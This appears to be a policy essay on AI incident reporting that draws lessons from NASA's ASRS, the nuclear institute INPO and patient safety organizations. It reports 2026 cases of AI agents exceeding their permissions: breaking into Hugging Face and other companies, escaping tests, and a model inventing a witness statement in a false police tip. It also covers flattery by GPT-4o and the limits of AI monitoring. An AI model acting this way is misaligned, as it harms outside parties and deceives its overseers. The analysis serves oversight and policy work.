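On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

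The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975 and asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA recognised its role in enforcing aviation rules would discourage people from trusting the program. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

ASRS takes reports from individuals. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from air traffic controllers.

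Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs above her assigned altitude and reports the mistake to NASA. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to use her report against her. If it learns of the mistake another way, it may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if four conditions are met. The mistake must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must have reported it within ten days, and the FAA must not have found her in violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

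NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says that two analysts, usually experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They may phone the pilot to ask what she heard and what she thought it meant. They combine her report with any others about the same event and remove whatever could identify her. NASA then returns the strip of the form with her name on it, as proof that she reported, and destroys the original, so that even NASA can no longer identify her. The FAA says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

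When a report describes a fixable hazard, the analysts alert whoever is responsible. After one such alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots wouldn't mistake a piece of pavement for part of the taxiway. NASA couldn't have ordered the change. NASA also publishes a selection of reports in an online database and a monthly newsletter, after removing details that could identify the people involved.

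### What ASRS's numbers can show

ASRS received an average of about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally gets more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million in all and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Most reports get much less attention than the pilot's report in the example. An older article by InvestigateWest found that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them.

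Much of the recent volume comes from airlines, which forward reports their staff filed in company systems. In its 2025 filing *Supporting Statement*, NASA expects forwarded reports to make up about 85% of the ASRS total. Processing them costs roughly $3 million a year.

NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions for crews at critical stages of flight, and with an early role in collision-avoidance equipment. But NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

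ASRS reports can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because the system excludes accidents and people choose whether to report everything else. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020 because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. A rise could likewise come from more mistakes, more flights, more trust in NASA or an easier form.

Flying has become much safer, but nobody can say how much of the improvement ASRS caused. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced a public database of AI incidents, reports an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and credits decades of improvements in safety systems and training. Confidential reports probably informed some of those improvements, but the industry already had strong reasons to prevent accidents. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore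 Drilling, which looked at other dangerous industries for comparison, notes that only 20% of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s, and that Boeing worked closely with the FAA to change that.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Its 22 members are all the companies licensed to run or build commercial nuclear plants in the United States, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO wrote the part of the report that describes its own work.

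Members must promptly send INPO details of what goes wrong at their plants. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, describes a typical case from 1989, in which poor drainage at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina caused an electrical fault. Maintenance workers trying to clear it put a cable in the wrong place, two pumps lost power, and the operator had to shut down the reactor. INPO told the other operators that the cause was a lack of preventive maintenance, and planned a second report on similar losses of power at three plants.

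Nuclear operators can't easily ignore INPO the way a bank can ignore a warning from FS-ISAC. INPO sends inspection teams, which include staff from other operators, to each site. These visits took place about every two years when Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* described the system. The teams check whether the plant has fixed earlier problems and give it an overall numerical score. If a member won't cooperate, INPO's chief executive can go to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership.

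The scores also affect insurance premiums. INPO gives its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities sponsor, so a badly run plant can cost its owner money long before it has an accident. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it makes sure the NRC finds out. NRC inspectors may read INPO's evaluations at the plant but can't take copies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

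A company that reports to INPO gets confidentiality, but not immunity from the regulator. Members may not pass INPO's reports outside their own organisations or use them for competitive advantage, and they are supposed to keep the reports out of lawsuits.

The public doesn't see the reports, and they can also affect what it learns from the government. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case concerned relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants. The public could still read the operators' event reports to the NRC, but wasn't told that the problem might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless.

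INPO told GAO that wider distribution would make operators defensive and lead them to aim for the legal minimum instead of trying to do better. That is a reasonable argument for keeping frank criticism of a plant's managers private, but a much weaker one for withholding technical details such as a valve setting.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. In the book *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees also treats the nuclear industry's self-regulation after the accident as a success.

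This is better evidence than there is for ASRS, because a plant's shutdowns are easy to count and INPO visits every plant. But every American operator belongs to INPO, so they can't be compared with similar non-members. Operators also had their own reasons to avoid shutdowns, since recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million, by an INPO executive's estimate. The NRC was also changing its inspections over the same years. It began examining equipment more closely after a serious failure in the mid-1980s at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which neither its earlier inspections nor INPO had prevented.

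### Hospitals and patient safety organizations

A hospital that investigates its own mistake has to worry that the patient's lawyers will use the investigation in court. Congress addressed this with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals, doctors, nursing homes and other healthcare providers can voluntarily report incidents, near misses and concerns to a patient safety organization (PSO), according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) in *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2015). PSOs act as independent outside experts, and AHRQ keeps the official list of them.

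Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because two vials look alike. The hospital can send a PSO an account of the mistake and an analysis of its causes. If other hospitals have reported mix-ups with the same vials, the PSO can see that the packaging is more to blame than the nurse, and recommend that hospitals store the drugs apart.

The law makes the report and analysis privileged and confidential, so the patient's lawyers generally can't obtain them. They can still get the medical record, and the patient can still sue. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 Statute and Rule* explains that the government can also fine anyone who breaches the confidentiality. TLP doesn't give senders this legal protection.

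Hospitals can describe incidents in AHRQ's Common Formats, which makes reports from different places easier to combine. HHS's *The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* says that AHRQ is responsible for creating a network of databases. Such databases can reveal national patterns, but patients can't read their hospital's reports.

AHRQ argues in *Legislation, Regulations, and Guidance* that the system gathers enough events in one protected place to find solutions faster. This rationale doesn't show that fewer patients have been harmed. Comparing hospitals that report with those that don't wouldn't show this either, because hospitals that volunteer their mistakes may already be more careful than most.

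Congress passed the law creating this protection in July 2005, but the regulation that implements it took effect only in January 2009, according to HHS's *Understanding Patient Safety Confidentiality*. If Congress created a similar privilege for AI failures, developers might train several generations of models before they could rely on it.

### How the three differ from an ISAC

| | ISAC | ASRS | INPO | Patient safety organizations |
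|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Member companies | Individuals, often through their airline | Member companies | Hospitals and other healthcare providers |
| Who holds the reports | The center's staff | NASA | An institute that the operators govern | Outside experts on a government list |
| Main protection | Confidentiality, plus the 2015 Act for data on attacks | Anonymity, and no fine or suspension for most honest mistakes | Confidentiality | Legal privilege, and fines for leaks |
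| How a lesson spreads | Alerts and machine-readable indicators | Alerts, a database and a newsletter | Event reports, followed by inspections | Analysis of pooled reports |
| What the public sees | Usually little | A selection of de-identified reports | None of its reports | Not the individual reports |

An ISAC can often share an indicator without describing the incident behind it, but accident reporting systems depend on that description. If ASRS had existed in October 1974 and had recorded the United crew's near miss only as "altitude error on approach", TWA's pilots would have learned little. They needed to know what the controller had said and how the crew had understood it.

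AI researchers disagree about how much narrative detail incident reports should keep. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incidents involving AI agents, recommends that standardised reports use broad categories instead of narrative text to protect privacy. It would allow more detail for some purposes, such as reproducing an incident. The freight company's deleted database might be categorised as "agent exceeded its permissions", which would let a recipient count such cases but not learn why they happened.

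Somebody also has to work out what caused each incident. NASA's analysts have decades of experience in the jobs described in the reports they read, and INPO borrows staff from its members. The people who understand how a training reward produces flattery mostly work for AI developers, so an independent recipient would have to hire them away or borrow them from the sender's rivals. Their job would also be harder because aircraft share a well-defined setting, as *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* points out, whereas people can use AI for anything.

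### What AI could borrow

AI policy researchers have recommended these models for years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggests learning from the nuclear industry, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate AI incident reports from liability and create independent investigators, as aviation does. It warns that without some separation between operators, regulators and investigators, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

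The easiest part of aviation's reporting system to copy would be having an independent organization receive the reports. NASA could do this because pilots trusted it and it had no power to punish them. A university or a non-profit might do the same for AI.

The FAA's bargain is harder to reproduce. The agency can offer not to suspend a pilot's licence because it has the power to do so. An engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose, and is more likely to fear being fired or sued for revealing trade secrets. The company fears losing customers and being sued. A regulator's promise not to impose a penalty wouldn't do much to ease these fears, and is worth even less if the regulator has few penalties to impose. The privilege for hospitals is closer to what a developer would want.

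A voluntary system can also exist alongside compulsory reporting. American pilots and airlines must still file legally required reports, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the EU combines mandatory and voluntary aviation reporting and protects the people who report. Similarly, an AI developer could be required to report an agent's break-in to the authorities but choose to report a near miss to a confidential center.

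### Hiding one sender among six

NASA removes names, but a reader may still be able to work out who sent a report from its other details. The large number of pilots who report makes each one harder to identify. If each of the 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots in February 2026 came from a different person, a reader who knew only the month and the occupation would have a 0.02% chance of guessing the sender. If the report mentions a type of aircraft that one in 20 of those pilots fly, about 235 candidates remain. If it also mentions an airport that one in ten of those 235 had used, about 23 remain.

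Suppose Alder, the invented developer, belongs to an exchange of six companies, as many as the FMF has. It reports through an intermediary that a training reward made its coding agent flatter users. Birch, another member, knows that it didn't send the report, so before reading it, Birch has five candidates and a 20% chance of guessing right. If Birch reads that the agent came out in the spring, and only Alder and one other candidate released an agent then, the chance rises to 50%. If the report includes the week of the release, Birch can tell that it came from Alder.

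| What the reader knows | Candidates among airline and air-taxi pilots | Candidates among dispatchers | Candidates among developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the occupation, or the membership of the exchange | 4,695 | 233 | 5 |
| One detail (aircraft type, or season of release) | About 235 | About 12 | 2 |
| Two details (also the airport, or the week) | About 23 | About 1 | 1 |

The proportions are invented, but the totals for pilots and dispatchers are NASA's. Dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights, sent only 233 reports that month, so two ordinary details could identify one of them. NASA would have to remove more detail from a dispatcher's report than from a pilot's, and an intermediary for six developers would have to remove even more.

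If Alder is the only developer known to reward its agent for users' ratings, mentioning that reward identifies Alder as surely as a release date does. The nuclear industry has faced the same problem with reports from abroad. In a letter about foreign operating data, the NRC asked INPO to remove unnecessary references to countries, facilities, dates and other specific characteristics before releasing the data. Readers may not need those details to learn from a report about a faulty valve, but they can't learn the lesson of Alder's report if the intermediary removes the reward from it.

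The earlier example, in which an intermediary cut the chance of a damaging leak from 10% to 1%, is therefore optimistic for an exchange this small, where Birch might guess what a leak would reveal.

### Delay, aggregation and more members

Delaying the report would make the release date less likely to identify Alder. Suppose the intermediary holds Alder's report until the end of the year and gives only the year of release. By then, all five of Birch's candidates have released a coding agent, so Birch again has only a 20% chance of guessing the source. The lesson would probably still be useful, but Birch could spend those months training its own agent with the same reward. The intermediary could avoid this by immediately sending a test for flattery and holding back the explanation. NASA does something similar when it sends an urgent alert before finishing its full analysis of a report.

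The intermediary could also wait until three of the six developers have reported the same fault, then publish a single lesson. If Birch didn't report it, Birch knows that three of the other five did, so the chance that Alder sent a report is 60%, three times as high as before. Alder may still prefer this approach, because Birch can't tell which details came from which company, and a fault that half the industry shares is less embarrassing.

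Aggregation works badly when there are few reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends categories broad enough that each contains enough reports, and acknowledges that broader categories give less detail. If the six developers sent a total of 12 reports a year, spread evenly over ten categories, and the intermediary published a category once it had five, each category would take more than four years to fill. At the rate NASA received reports in 2023, each would fill in about four hours. An unusual failure might never reach five reports, even if it was the most dangerous one.

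Adding members would make reports harder to trace, but mainly for companies that use AI. If the exchange admitted 500 companies that run agents, details as common as the pilots' aircraft type and airport would leave two or three possible sources for the freight company's report instead of one, which is still hardly anonymous. The report would probably also identify the model's developer, which may not have agreed to be identified. A report on a training reward can only come from a company that trains models, so adding hundreds of freight companies and hospitals wouldn't hide Alder.

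### Confidential without being anonymous

INPO lets its members learn about each other's mistakes but keeps that information from outsiders. Employees of other operators walk around a plant, interview its staff and know exactly whose mistakes they are looking at. This is a more realistic model for AI than NASA's, because with only a few developers it would be hard to hide which one had an incident.

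This would be a lot to ask of the leading AI developers, though, because they compete directly, while a utility in Georgia and one in Illinois have little reason to compete for customers. Alder would have to let Birch's engineers examine its training methods and trust them not to use what they saw. The FMF's members already accept limits on how they use shared information, but its public account of the agreement doesn't mention inspections or any effect on insurance.

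INPO's members tolerate all this because they think one company's accident could ruin the others. The Deepwater Horizon commission found the same motive in aviation, where people who lose trust in one airline may stop flying altogether. It contrasted both industries with American offshore drilling, where the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards while also lobbying for oil companies. Industry representatives told the commission that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". INPO stays out of public and legislative campaigns for nuclear power. The FMF, whose executive director has advised Congress on AI policy, would have to decide whether it could combine safety work with policy work.

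Even in nuclear power, newcomers don't necessarily feel that they share a fate with the rest of the industry. Of nine companies in a government pilot program for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026, though others said they might join. Camacho reports that some see it as more red tape. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce its own inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. If that culture depends on a strict regulator in the background, reducing inspections could weaken it.

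An AI version of INPO's approach could begin with breakouts, where the victim's disclosure often identifies the developer. After July 2026, OpenAI couldn't hide that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and METR examined their behaviour from outside the company. Under INPO's approach, engineers from Anthropic and Google would have joined that investigation, returned later to check OpenAI's fixes, and expected OpenAI's engineers to do the same at their companies.

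## Who needs the lesson but is not a member?

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, an AI model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. It claimed on a police form to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but those instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

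Anthropic belongs to the FMF, so it could have warned five other developers in confidence, and they could have checked whether their own tests had the same gap. But a police department doesn't belong to a developers' exchange, and neither do most other organisations whose websites an agent might visit.

### Outside the channel

Victims need the lesson most urgently. TechRadar names Hugging Face, the Medicare portal of Services Australia, US State Department forms and a security vendor among the places that developers' agents reached in 2026. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, according to the article, so they had little reason to join a group for companies that do.

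Deployers need to know whether the agents they run could make the same mistake. They also have evidence that developers lack. A developer can see which commands its agent issued, but often only the company whose systems received those commands can see their effects. A TechRadar article contrasts a handful of AI labs with the tens of thousands of companies that use their models. An exchange limited to the labs would miss most of what happens in ordinary use.

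A deployer could ask for warnings in its contract. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notifications and vendors' responsibilities. Such terms would help a freight company that buys its agent directly from the developer. If the company instead buys from a software company that rents the model from a cloud provider, the warning has to pass through three contracts, and a missing clause in any of them would stop it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

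Users can rarely negotiate terms. Someone who asked GPT-4o in late April 2025 whether to quit a job needed to hear within days that the model had become too agreeable. An explanation shared only with other developers would not have helped that person.

Smaller developers can make the same mistakes as the FMF's members and have fewer staff to notice them. Even if the FMF opens its exchange to other frontier companies, a university laboratory or a start-up that adapts somebody else's model may not qualify. Sharing with foreign developers is harder, because American companies already exchange information to stop Chinese developers from copying their models and are unlikely to explain their training methods to them. The American companies could still share the lesson from Philadelphia, which reveals nothing about how Anthropic trains its models.

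Independent researchers supply some of the incident information. CNA reported that they found some of the 2026 breakouts before the companies disclosed them. Critics cited in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) object that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and investigate incidents. If those organisations could report only to a private exchange, other researchers could not check their conclusions.

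The public needs less detail than any of these groups, but voters and legislators can't judge whether AI developers need stricter rules without knowing roughly how often those developers' agents get out of control and who gets hurt.

### How long the news took

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it.

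In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim disclosed the intrusion first, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In the Australian case, OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the breach. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The last two figures come from TechRadar's article, which doesn't separate the time before and after the developer found out.

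That split matters when choosing a remedy. If Anthropic had been required to notify the police within 72 hours of discovery, the police would have heard by October 1 instead of October 7, still 75 days after the tip. A 15-day limit would have made no difference. Only better monitoring could have shortened the ten weeks before discovery.

Monitoring may be the larger problem across the industry too. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. This is speculation, but if it is even roughly right, nobody has noticed most of the unreported incidents, and no disclosure rule would reveal them.

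Late notice can also leave a victim without evidence, because companies typically keep audit logs for only 90 days, according to TechRadar. Australia heard from OpenAI after 84 days, when logs kept for that long would have had six days left. A company that first heard of Gemini's breach after four months would probably have had no relevant logs left to search.

The false tip did little damage. The police website flagged it as spam before it reached investigators, and the department found no sign of unauthorised access. Anthropic said that this and the other incidents it had identified "had minimal real-world impact". The police still called the delay "unacceptable". Their criticism is fair, because officials haven't explained why the website flagged the tip, and a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

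### Whom the October guidance puts first

Three of the ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) concern reporting to affected parties, the government and the public, listed in that order.

According to National Law Review, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't the final target. If an agent broke into a cloud provider to reach a bank, the developer should notify both. It should also give the victims' response teams a timeline and transcripts, and share the lessons with the companies that supplied the model, the evaluation or the infrastructure.

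Next, the developer makes the reports that the law requires, including any to CISA and law enforcement. It should then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near misses. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. For example, if the agent used a stolen password, the developer would report that, as it might in a normal cybersecurity report, and also explain what task the agent was doing when it decided to use the password.

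According to The Vanguard USA, the developer should then inform the public, where appropriate and as early as feasible. The steps can overlap, since National Law Review describes reporting as continuing throughout an incident.

Notifying the victims first makes sense because they can still change passwords and save their logs. But the document is voluntary, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. In National Law Review's summary, the duty to notify covers parties whose systems the agent compromised or exploited. The Philadelphia police might not count, since the model only filled in a public form, but Anthropic told them anyway.

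The official descriptions also differ on how much harm an incident must involve. NSA (2026) describes control incidents as having "real-world impacts", but the guidance includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A developer that read only the NSA's statement might not report an agent that escaped its limits but stayed on the company's network.

The agencies also want developers to create a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents to them. Hugging Face could have used one as soon as it suspected an AI agent, but the police couldn't have, because the tip appeared to come from a person.

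Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences. National Law Review predicts that courts will use the practices to judge whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A developer that told its victims nothing for months might then have trouble defending itself, even though it had broken no reporting law.

### What the law requires

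Several laws do require reports, but their triggers are narrow:

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" under the Act; from 2 to 15 days under the code | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
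| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Exempt from the state's public-records law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a state office | Similar to California's | 72 hours | The report goes to the state, not to the public |
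| CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure | Operators of critical infrastructure, to CISA | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransoms | Exempt from federal public-records requests |

The EU's duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. Meta refused to sign it but still has to obey the Act. The code gives developers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. A separate duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed its main rules for those systems until at least December 2027.

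SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, also lets members of the public report incidents to the California office. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

CIRCIA, passed in 2022, isn't yet in operation. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Its final terms could differ from those in the table. Until the rule takes effect, federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents to CISA under other rules, while most companies can choose whether to use its reporting form. CISA updated the form in November, adding questions about malware, hacking, social engineering and insider threats, and a standard vocabulary for attackers' techniques. A company that an agent has broken into could describe a lot of the break-in in those terms, but the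 developer would still need somewhere to explain the agent's task and training.

The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would add another duty by making large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours.

On a plain reading, none of these laws would have revealed the Philadelphia tip in 2026, because nobody died, no infrastructure failed and no investigator acted on it. They wouldn't have revealed GPT-4o's flattery either, unless someone could connect it to serious harm.

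The Hugging Face attack is less clear. It caused no known death or injury, so under SB 53 much would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and showed a greater risk of catastrophe by doing so. The California law also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and lawyers could argue about whether that covers OpenAI's test of hacking ability. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches looks like a better fit, but it is uncertain how far the Act applies to a model that a developer has only tested internally.

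The deadlines are much shorter than the delays seen in 2026, but most of the known incidents probably fell below the reporting thresholds. Even when a company has to report, the law doesn't ensure that the lesson reaches a deployer or a rival. Starting in 2027, the California office must publish anonymised summaries every year. These are useful for spotting trends but will come too late to warn anybody.

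### Public collections

The AI Incident Database has collected public accounts of harm from AI since 2020. Anyone can submit a case, usually a link to a news article, and human editors decide whether to add it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses software to search the news and sort the results. The monitor also includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm.

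Neither collection has membership requirements, deadlines or confidentiality rules. A researcher in Nairobi can read the same entries as one at Google. A small developer planning a test on random websites could search for earlier cases before starting.

Both depend on someone else making the incident public. Neither could have listed the Philadelphia tip in August, because even Anthropic didn't know about it. News articles also tend to explain what an AI system did better than why. Journalists are more likely to cover a murder tip than a deleted customer database, so a count of entries over time partly measures what the press finds interesting.

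The collections would improve if developers sent them short, factual accounts of their own incidents in a common format. This wouldn't require any new institution, but developers would have to publish failures they could have kept private.

### Should sharing trigger a duty to report?

The Frontier Model Forum thinks governments should keep confidential sharing separate from official reporting. It describes sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions that depends on trust. Reporting happens after a defined event, goes from a company to an authority, and is usually compulsory. The Forum argues that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part in an exchange can expose them to reporting requirements.

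Suppose an engineer at Alder, one of the two invented developers, sees that an agent tried to reach the internet from a sealed test and might have succeeded. In a purely voluntary exchange, she can write two lines to her counterpart at Birch that afternoon. If her message could start a 72-hour legal deadline, Alder's lawyers will want to read it first. They may tell her to wait until she is certain, and Birch could run the same test in the meantime.

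The FMF objects to defining reportable incidents too broadly, because authorities would receive so many reports that they would miss the serious ones. It also objects to deadlines that are too short for a company to work out the cause, because the resulting reports would be unreliable.

The FMF's members are the companies that would have to report, so they benefit from this argument. It is still a reasonable account of how a cautious company would behave.

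The opposing concern is that a private exchange can replace telling anyone else. This has happened in the nuclear industry, where US regulators sometimes held back a public safety notice once INPO had warned operators privately. With AI, six companies could know that a type of agent breaks out of tests while deployers keep buying it. An official who had heard that the industry was "already sharing" might see less need to ask questions. The breakouts that became public only through independent researchers suggest that developers won't always volunteer such information.

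These positions conflict less than they seem to. The FMF objects to making sharing trigger a duty to report, but a legislature can make the incident itself the trigger. Alder would then have to report a serious breakout whether or not it had told Birch, and telling Birch would not add to that duty or fulfill it.

A regulator could use the engineer's message as evidence of when Alder knew about the breakout, and so show that Alder reported it late. Legislators could bar regulators from using messages to the exchange this way, while still letting them demand Alder's own logs. But investigators would then need longer to establish when Alder knew, and might fail if Alder had deleted the logs.

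Near misses deserve more secrecy than incidents that affect outsiders. If an agent tries to bypass an access control inside Alder's network and fails, there is no victim to notify, and compulsory publication would mostly discourage Alder from recording such attempts. If the agent gets into somebody else's system, the victim has to know anyway, so Alder has a much weaker case for keeping the incident quiet.

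### One incident, three documents

A company could satisfy most of both concerns by dividing what it knows into a fast warning, a protected analysis of causes and a public summary. The draft SAFE rules already have some of these parts, but they include no legal protection and leave publication to what is "appropriate". The version below would need legislation for its protections and for the duty to publish. The deadlines are illustrative and run from the day the company discovers the incident:

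| | Warning | Causal analysis | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 3 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| Recipients | Victims, plus developers and deployers at risk of the same failure | A center's analysts, and developers who agree to limits on use | Everyone, including the public databases |
| Contents | What happened, when, and what to check or block | Instructions, permissions, training, missed tests and a test for others to run | What the agent did, who was affected, whether the company has fixed it, and the main dates |
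| Protection | Regulators can't use it as evidence of what the company knew | Courts and regulators can't obtain it, but can still obtain the underlying records | None |

For the Philadelphia tip, the deadlines would be October 1 for the warning, October 28 for the summary and December 27 for the analysis. The police would learn when the tip was submitted, what it said and that it was false. Other developers would learn that an agent given a long list of prohibited actions had still submitted a form, and could search their own logs for forms that day.

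Staff time is a small part of the burden of sending a warning. The company also needs someone on duty who can send it without a week of approvals, and contacts at organisations it may never have dealt with. A fast warning is also less likely to be accurate. On the third day, the company may have the wrong cause or an incomplete list of victims, and it will have to send corrections. If too many warnings turn out to be false alarms, recipients will stop reading them.

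The analysis is probably the most expensive document to produce. The October guidance would have the developer preserve model weights, intermediate versions, test environments, logs and the actions its systems blocked, as far as the investigation needs them. People should verify the key facts, and any AI system used to cross-check them should come from a different model family. National Law Review warns that storing all this can conflict with privacy rules about deleting personal data. In the Philadelphia case, engineers would have to find out why the model invented a witness statement instead of leaving the form alone, which is harder than noticing that the instructions didn't mention forms.

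The protection also disadvantages people harmed by an agent, who couldn't use the developer's own explanation in court. As with the hospitals' privilege, courts could still obtain the underlying records, here the logs, instructions and transcripts. But injured people would have to pay their own experts to interpret them, which many couldn't afford. Without the privilege, though, the developer's lawyers might prevent anyone from writing a frank analysis.

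For the company, publishing the summary mainly risks reputational damage and lawsuits. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Publication could also harm others by showing criminals a flaw that nobody has repaired or by naming a victim who would rather stay anonymous. A company should therefore be able to ask the center for more time, up to a fixed limit, and the victim should decide whether to be named.

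The summary should give the dates when the incident happened, when it was discovered and when the company told the victims. These dates are easy to include, and they let readers tell whether a developer monitors its agents badly or tells victims late, which are problems that need different remedies. In Philadelphia, most of the delay was in discovering the incident.

The duty to publish also needs a threshold. It could apply whenever an agent acts on an outsider's systems without permission, or whenever a faulty model may have harmed its users. That would include GPT-4o's flattery, and also the Philadelphia tip if permission to visit a public website doesn't extend to submitting false information. Near misses would need no individual summary, though the center could publish a yearly count. If there really were thousands of escapes in a summer, companies could put those with the same cause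 into one summary to avoid the flood of reports that the FMF worries about.

A small developer would have more trouble doing all this than Anthropic or OpenAI would. The center could lend it analysts for the causal analysis and accept a one-page summary. Deployers such as the freight company might send only the warning and their logs and leave the explanation to the developer, since usually only the developer can test it.
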